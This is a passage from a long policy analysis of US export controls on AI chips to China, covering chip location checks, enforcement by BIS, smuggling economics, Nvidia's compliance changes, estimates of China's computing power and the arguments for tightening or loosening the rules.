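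Officials can also track chips in transit, when the chips are switched off. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A tracker can show a crate's route while agents still have time to intercept it, but a smuggler who unpacks the servers may find the device.

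### Objections to location checks

Some critics fear that any channel that lets an outsider query a chip will also let hackers in. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. The risk depends heavily on the design. A function that only signs a random number does not need access to the customer's data or the power to stop the chip, so its makers can keep it small and let outsiders inspect the code. The 5G design, by contrast, gives the chip permission to run for a short time after each successful check, and the chip stops when the permission expires. Anyone who took control of that system could shut down a data centre that had broken no rules.

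Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with Chinese ties. Nvidia's software has weakened the first argument. The second is correct, but customer checks can supply some of the missing context. Location data can also give officials useful evidence of whether a server went from Malaysia to China, even if they don't know who rents it.

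CSIS asks whether built-in controls would damage foreign trust in American technology. Customers have reason to worry that a rival government would know how many chips they own and when the chips run. CSET would have a certified third party operate the servers so that chip designers don't police their own sales. That party could also send BIS only the exceptions, which would keep an honest owner's records private. Some customers would still prefer chips without these controls, but few suppliers can offer large quantities of such chips with the same performance.

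The most serious accusation came from China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors, and no public evidence contradicts it, but the proposals in Congress were real. Publishing the code would answer some of China's concerns, though a buyer can never fully confirm what is inside a chip with billions of transistors. Chinese distrust matters mainly if American policy aims to keep China buying H200s rather than to keep accelerators out of the country.

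The checks can be worth having even if owners can break them. Ansari argues that hardware controls should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than make it impossible. An owner who breaks a seal or stops a chip from reporting then gives investigators a reason to visit.

### Why cheap parts are out of reach

None of this suits a voltage converter, which has no individual serial number to register, no processor to sign a message and no network connection. Secure storage for a key would cost more than the part. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how hard it already is to track millions of individual chips through the supply chain. Even a perfect record would end when a distributor sold a reel to a trading company, so distributors have to bear the responsibility.

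A Jetson module has a serial number and enough computing power to sign a message, but it often works offline, as in the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. If Nvidia treated every offline module as suspicious, it would also investigate legitimate ones, such as those running farm robots or left unused by students.

### BIS and its partners

Checks deter smugglers only if somebody acts on the results. According to Tavenner, BIS finds most diversion through trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad. It has to use the same methods for machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products.

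BIS is small for this job. It had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and 500 to 600 staff. It had about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2023 only one of them was responsible for South-East Asia and Australia. It completed a record of more than 1,500 checks of foreign buyers that year, but these covered every kind of controlled product. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would not fully close the gap.

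Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says these limits have made a crackdown on smuggling "almost impossible". The recent prosecutions show that this is too pessimistic, though they depended heavily on tips and luck. Bureaucracy Times points out that the November rule doesn't establish how much suspected diversion more licensing could prevent, compared with better enforcement of the old rules. More applications from Malaysia will also take up time that officials might otherwise spend investigating sales there.

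Avellar and Grunewald would reduce BIS's workload by letting it accredit private auditors to do much of the checking. Exporters would presumably pay the auditors, which avoids a large increase in government staff but creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of their inspections.

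BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without another government's help, but the Justice Department needs that help to arrest and extradite a suspect abroad. Some governments, such as Taiwan's and Singapore's, are willing to act under their own laws. Singapore used a fraud charge because it doesn't consider itself legally bound to enforce another country's unilateral controls. A fraud charge works if the buyer lied to the supplier, but it would be much less useful against a supplier who knew the truth and sold the servers anyway.

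BIS has some leverage over governments that refuse inspections. Under a policy from October 2022, it starts to restrict a company if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, and it can begin moving the company to the Entity List after another 60. The threat of these restrictions matters to a real data centre operator that needs more American chips, but less to the owner of a front company, who can register a new one.

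### Penalties and the smuggler's profit

A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. In civil cases, BIS can fine a company about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Actual penalties vary widely. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking tools for SMIC, roughly twice the value of the goods. The foundry GlobalFoundries, which reported its own violation, paid $500,000 in 2024 for sending $17 million worth of wafers to a company affiliated with SMIC, or about 3% of their value. Leniency encourages companies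 to report their own violations, but a fine that small does little to deter further violations.

All four are established companies with assets that the United States can reach. The following illustrative calculation shows why that matters. Every input is an assumption except the selling price, which is close to what sellers in China reportedly asked for an eight-chip B200 server in 2025.

- A smuggler buys and ships 100 servers at $400,000 each, for a total of $40 million.
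- A Chinese buyer pays $500,000 each, or $50 million, so the smuggler earns $10 million if nobody intervenes.
- If agents seize the servers before delivery, the smuggler loses the $40 million and receives nothing.
- An established exporter also pays a fine of twice the sale, or $100 million. A front company has nothing left to pay with.

**Expected profit = (1 − chance of detection) × margin − chance of detection × loss if caught**

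| Chance of detection | Front company, servers seized | Front company, detected after delivery | Established exporter, servers seized and full fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.5 million | $10 million | $8.5 million |
| 5% | $7.5 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $10 million | −$5 million |
| 20% | $0 | $10 million | −$20 million |
| 30% | −$5 million | $10 million | −$35 million |

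The established exporter should refuse the deal once the chance of detection passes about 7%, while the front company breaks even at 20%. If investigators discover the sale only after the buyer has paid, the front company's owners keep the $10 million whatever the chance of detection, unless somebody can recover the money or arrest them.

Delay-based location has a weakness in timing, because a chip has to be installed and connected before it can respond, and by then the smuggler may have closed the company. The signal still helps investigators identify the route and stop the next order, and it can lead them to someone to prosecute. But prison deters only people who expect to be arrested, and the one reported sentence in the Los Angeles case was a year and a day. Seizing servers at the warehouse or the airport punishes the smuggler much more directly.

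Repeated sales are riskier than a single one. If investigators have a 5% chance of detecting each shipment, and the risks are independent, they have a 64% chance of detecting at least one of a group's 20 shipments. This favours people who make one large sale and disappear.

Enforcement can also raise prices. If seizures make servers scarcer in China and the price rises to $600,000, the smuggler's margin doubles to $20 million, and the front company breaks even at a 33% chance of detection instead of 20%. The Chinese buyer pays more and gets fewer chips, which is part of the policy's purpose, but smuggling becomes more attractive to anyone willing to take the risk. CSET accepts that location checks would deter some smuggling but says nobody can know how much.

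### Nvidia's compliance posts

Sellers can stop a shipment earlier than BIS can, because they see the order first. On 17 November 2026, with Jensen Huang out of office, Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls. The committee, chaired by Suzanne Nora Johnson, meets at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. Nvidia's trade compliance and national security teams were to report directly to the committee and to the interim chief executive, Colette Kress.

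Huang returned six days later. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer, whose duties would include overseeing export controls. According to the announcement, the officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*, notes that the company originally intended the officer to report to a board committee. Nvidia has also appointed a vice president to lead a new team that will work with the intelligence community, and it promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

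That change matters because Huang, the chief executive, is also responsible for sales, and a compliance officer might have to examine his contact with a former Megaspeed executive. The officer will need the power to take a problem to the committee without Huang's permission, and to stop an order while somebody looks into it.

Nvidia also needs information from the companies that resell its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the new measures to affect Nvidia's sales partners, particularly those with business in Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia could require those partners to report the final user and serial numbers for every large order. In the Houston case, Hao Global ordered from Lenovo, so Nvidia would have needed Lenovo's records even to learn the customer's name.

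## Measuring whether the controls achieve their aims

Even if Nvidia's new compliance officer can confirm that a customer's chips are where they should be, that will not show whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI or weakened China's armed forces. Officials often mention these two aims together, but measuring them requires different evidence, and a control can achieve one without the other.

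If the controls slow frontier AI, Chinese developers should have less computing power than they want, pay more for it, and release new models later or serve fewer customers. If the controls deny military capability, weapons laboratories should be cancelling projects, waiting longer or settling for worse chips. A Chinese chatbot that is six months behind its American rivals is evidence about the first aim, but it is almost no evidence of whether a weapons laboratory got the 50 chips it needed.

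The main difficulty for both aims is that nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Since 2022, American companies have spent heavily on data centres, Beijing has discouraged purchases of some American chips, and Chinese engineers have learned to do more with less computing power. Part of today's gap between the two countries would exist even without the controls.

### Counting China's computing power

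The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria published in spring 2026. He measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
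| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports and a simulation |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and sales estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Known data-centre projects and a simulation |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies. The third row overstates China's independence because Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and many of them contain foreign dies and memory.

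A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Its author worked separately from Zakaria, so the agreement is mildly reassuring, but he says that his method involved a lot of guesswork and that both totals may be wrong.

The smuggling row has the widest range relative to its size. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The next table shows how much this matters by changing the smuggling figure and keeping the other three rows fixed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The table applies that share to a world total of about 20 million H100e, which gives 14.4 million for the American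 side.

| Smuggling estimate | Smuggled (H100e) | China's total | US total divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's median | 452,000 | 2.84 million | 5.1 |
| ChinaTalk's median, doubled | 904,000 | 3.29 million | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 3.05 million | 4.7 |
| Epoch AI's median, doubled | 1,320,000 | 3.71 million | 3.9 |
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 1,600,000 | 3.99 million | 3.6 |

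Doubling ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate adds 16% to China's total, or 25% to the computing power physically inside the country. Smuggling is a serious failure of enforcement, but uncertainty about its size does not change the overall comparison, because the United States keeps a large lead in every row.

Rented capacity matters more. Doubling it would add 36%, and the evidence for it is no better. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is roughly all the capacity that cloud companies had available to rent, so the true figure must be far lower. No American cloud company would tell Zakaria what share of its chips served Chinese customers. In August 2026, BIS was still trying to work out the scale of the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The licensing rule it introduced in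 November could eventually produce much better figures.

Other estimates of the American lead vary because they count different things. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which favours tighter controls, calculates a 16-fold lead in computing power for training.

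Counting in H100e also favours the United States. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has about 20% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so by that measure those purchases equal nearly 1.8 million H100s, and China's total legal purchases rise from 460,000 to about 2 million. The controls of 2023 and 2024 therefore let through several times more useful capacity for running finished models than the first table suggests.

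IFP estimated in October 2026 that China's total AI computing capacity was 4.6 million H100e and would reach 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips providing about 65%, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026). The forecast includes a rise in rented capacity from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e. IFP made it before BIS restricted renting, so the rental figure for 2027 is probably too high if the rule works at all. But the 600,000 or so H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would add more capacity than ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips if Beijing let them in.

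### How much more China might have had

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so a fixed budget buys about 63% (1 ÷ 1.6) as much as it would without them. There are few other counterfactual estimates.

Because China's capacity is growing, that loss can also be expressed as a delay:

**Delay in years = ln(price ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

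In IFP's forecast, China's computing power grows by a factor of 1.91 (8.8 ÷ 4.6) in roughly a year. At that rate, the delay is about nine months, the time computing power takes to grow by 60% (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 1.91, or 0.47 ÷ 0.65). This assumes that Chinese companies don't raise their budgets to compensate, and the 60% estimate predates the restrictions of 2025 and 2026.

The estimated effect is larger if Nvidia's earlier sales are used as the baseline. The company told investors in November 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had provided 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had taken 20% of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, they would have about 4 million. They acquired about 0.9 million in foreign chips, legally or through smugglers. But American companies' spending has grown so fast that China's share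 would probably have fallen even without the controls.

By these two methods, China would have between 1.6 and 2.1 times its present computing power without the controls. The higher figure also includes the effect of Beijing discouraging purchases, so the lower one is probably closer to the effect of the American rules alone.

### Huawei's largest sites and the American record

A country's total computing power doesn't show how much any one developer can use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough concentrated capacity for one laboratory to match the Americans, so a threefold American lead in total chips may offer less protection than it seems.

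The best recent evidence on concentration is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. Cooling equipment has to remove nearly all the heat the servers produce, so its size indicates how much power they can draw. The images also showed blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, both signs that the servers were running.

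Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's chip sales when each building opened that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times that much, and about 8 times the top of the range.

Huawei's Horinger campus has about as much computing power as the largest American data centre had in August 2024, when a Google site in Nebraska held the record at about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). On this measure China is two years behind. Epoch AI finds that the record has since doubled every seven months, while its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

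China is short of chips rather than electricity. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.3 for a real H100 in its server, and China can supply the extra power. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so its size does not seem unusual. They could have missed a secret site, though a building that needs hundreds of megawatts of cooling is difficult to hide from satellites.

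### What Chinese models show about the controls

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are. IFP puts the models' lag at about 6.5 months, and Wang puts it at six to nine. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may widen to as much as nine months.

A short lag could mean that the controls have failed, but it could also reflect advantages that followers have regardless of chips. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Beijing has rejected such accusations, and the committee has a political interest in finding a large effect.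 Distillation certainly happens, but it's hard to say how many months it saves.

Chinese developers have also become very efficient. Kyle Chan described several of their methods in testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP. With DeepSeek's sparse attention, a model processes only the relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing every word with every other. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, developed a related design that handles up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) with far less memory. The shortage of chips probably encouraged this work. For Washington, that is a drawback of the controls, but a limited one, because Chinese laboratories publish many of these methods and American laboratories can use them on far more chips.

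Lennart Heim's more basic objection, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that comparing each country's best model is the wrong test, because a country with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many AI workers even if the models are equally good. Evidence on use shows a wide gap. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free models explain some of the revenue difference, so revenue is only a rough guide to how much work the models do.

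Release schedules might show the effect of a control more directly. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This usefully compares the same company with and without the chips, but it is a forecast from unnamed sources. It also assumes a total loss of access, whereas the November rule still allows some renting without a licence. The dates of Moonshot's next two or three major models will be better evidence.

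DeepSeek has gone furthest in using Huawei's chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT version in Inner Mongolia. Each has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so 160,000 would match roughly 80,000 H100s, about the same capacity as Horinger. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models rather than train them.

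Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If the claim is accurate, China can train large models without Nvidia, though at a higher cost and on a smaller scale than the leading American laboratories.

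Chinese executives disagree about how much the controls hurt. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* (August 2025), a Huawei manager says Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the controls. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders are lowering expectations because they have less computing power than their US competitors. Each group has a reason to give the account it does, since Huawei sells chips and the AI companies have to buy them. The buyers' account agrees better with the counts above.

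### Which military tasks need accelerators

Military uses of AI need very different amounts of computing power. The figures in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Task | To develop the system | To use it | Effect of limits on accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a missile by satellite and inertial navigation | No AI training | A microcontroller and a few other cheap parts | None |
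| Recognising targets from a drone | A few accelerators or games cards for days or weeks | One edge module | Very small |
| Simulating a hypersonic vehicle | No AI training | Many server processors, sometimes with accelerators | Small |
| Searching satellite images | Tens of accelerators | Several accelerators in a data centre | Small |
| Summarising intelligence with a published language model | None | One eight-chip server or more | Small |
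| Searching for software flaws on a large scale | A frontier model | Hundreds or thousands of accelerators | Possibly large |
| Building a frontier model for military use | Tens of thousands of accelerators or more | Depends on the number of users | Large |

Even small quantities of chips matter because a single server can hold a large language model. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and one with eight H20s has 768, so V3 fits on either. The Chinese military can download V3 for free. To stop it from using the model, the controls would have to prevent it from getting even one such server.

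Procurement records confirm that small orders are common. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study, identified 97 AI chips in 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and the buyers generally went through intermediaries. Those purchases predate the controls, so they show what the military wanted when it could still buy freely.

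C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists tenders and contracts from Chinese institutions with possible links to defence. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract that included four restricted A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for a system to control a container terminal remotely.

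These orders are still tiny, and they show that Chinese institutions expect to find restricted chips on the open market. They are weaker evidence of military use, because the stated purposes are a communications platform and a container port, the academy belongs to an industry ministry, and the university's tender had not led to a contract. Secret military programmes would not appear in public tenders, so there may be larger purchases that nobody outside China has seen.

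Making chips scarce is a poor way to keep them from a military that needs relatively few. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100 equivalents within its borders. If the armed forces needed 2,000 for their most important projects, and tighter controls had removed 90% of the national supply, the remaining 180,000 would still be 90 times the military's requirement, and a government can give its own laboratories priority. The controls could therefore plausibly achieve their military aim for very large projects, such as a dedicated frontier model or cyber operations that run thousands of AI agents at once. Restricting training accelerators has very little bearing on drones and missiles, including the Kh-69, whose electronics are mostly simple.

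### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls have given China's chipmakers a protected market. Sales figures appear to support this strongly. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to about 50%, and Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China in the following quarter. Huawei says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews.

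Output is a better measure here than market share, because a company's share rises when its main competitor has to leave, even if it makes no more chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. That is rapid growth, but those 1.5 million chips would be equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's production that year, so Huawei would account for less than 4% of the two companies' combined output.

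Some of that growth has also come from foreign factories. Epoch AI attributes about 430,000 of the 2026 chips to stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and another 80,000 to newly smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China's effort to make its own chips also began long before October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund with roughly $20 billion in 2014 and released its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018. Chinese production of mature chips has also expanded enormously, even though China could buy most foreign products in that market freely. This suggests that the Chinese government would have supported its AI chipmakers whatever the United States did.

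The controls have probably made China's effort to build its own chip industry larger and more urgent. Washington had already cut off the telecommunications company ZTE for a time in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. Beijing's third chip fund, in 2024, was bigger than the first two combined. Private companies also changed their behaviour. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to put engineers to work on Huawei's software if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

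The argument is weakest on customers, because Huawei has more than it can supply. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company postponed sales abroad for that reason. More American chips in China would shorten the queue for Ascends but not necessarily reduce the number Huawei sells. The controls on chips have increased Chinese demand for domestic accelerators, but this effect has so far been much smaller than that of the controls on tools and memory, which have limited how many China can make.

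### The case for tightening and enforcing the controls

Those who want stricter rules, such as McGuire and the researchers at IAPS, base their case on China's shortage of AI chips. IFP argues that American chips would add to China's total supply because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand, and that Beijing would keep favouring Chinese suppliers anyway. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

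The shortage is large, but CFR overstates it elsewhere when it writes that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, so Nvidia's output would have to grow almost eightfold in a year for CFR's claim to be true.

There is also a safety argument for the controls. Some people at AI companies want to slow the most dangerous kinds of development, particularly AI systems that build their own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, explains their reasoning that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. A large lead in computing power would give American laboratories time to be careful. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the United States using its lead that way.

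Rhodium Group modelled the American lead under two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The strict policy raises the 2027 lead from 6 times to 12 times. The results for 2030 depend heavily on Chinese factories.

| American lead in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
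|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows quickly, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a five-fold lead, the same as it would have under the looser policy if Chinese production grew slowly.

### The case for putting tools first

That result is a good argument for prioritising chipmaking tools. A data centre replaces its accelerators after several years, while a scanner can make chips for ten or twenty years. In the table, limits on chips are far more effective if limits on tools also hold. IFP likewise attributes China's inability to make AI chips at scale to the tool controls, although it also supports strict limits on chips.

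Someone who accepts this could still sell older accelerators to China in the meantime, reasoning that those chips will soon be out of date. This approach is weak in the near term, because restrictions on new tools do little about machines already in China, and advances in AI over the next two years may matter more than factory capacity in 2030. High-bandwidth memory deserves the same priority as tools, because its supply limits Huawei's chip output now. Epoch AI estimates that even smuggling ten times the domestic supply of usable memory in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

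### The case for selling to China

Huang would rather keep Chinese developers on American technology. They already write software for Nvidia's CUDA, and Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable and poorly documented. Developers who stay with CUDA don't help find and fix the faults in Huawei's software. Chip sales to China also pay for American research and give Washington a supply it can threaten to cut off.

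Liao adds in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that comparisons of single chips underestimate Huawei, because it connects many weaker processors into one large machine. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei is also competitive on cost for some uses. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, an Nvidia B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often matters more for running a model.

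This is the best case for selling, and the software part of it is right. But it depends on Beijing allowing the imports, and Beijing has held back imports of the H200 even though Chinese companies want them. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it is prepared to cut off supplies, and each time it does so, as with the H20 in 2025, Chinese buyers have more reason to switch to other suppliers. Dependence on American hardware also doesn't lead the world to use American models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

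Renting avoids some of these problems. An American cloud company can see how many chips a Chinese customer uses and can end the service in minutes, but nobody can recall an H200 once it has been sold to China. If Washington wants China to depend on American chips, it would do better to rent them out than to sell them. In Rhodium Group's model, however, the United States loses much of its lead even if it rents them out.

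### China's objection

Chinese officials reject the distinction between a military control and an economic one. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression". American statements and rules give that accusation some support. Six months earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and certain other technologies. The foundry rule now requires a licence for an ordinary Chinese phone processor, and the rule on renting applies to civilian companies regardless of what they are developing.

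"Containment" describes the rest of the trade less well. The United States leaves most of its technology exports to China unrestricted and has licensed hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Chinese policy also makes it hard for an exporter to establish that a civilian customer will not help the armed forces. Still, the military evidence supports part of the Chinese complaint. Most of the weapons in the table above need so little computing power that controls on this scale make sense mainly as a way to hold back China's AI industry as a whole. American officials would have to defend that aim openly, but they could do so on security grounds, since a frontier model can have military uses that nobody has planned yet.
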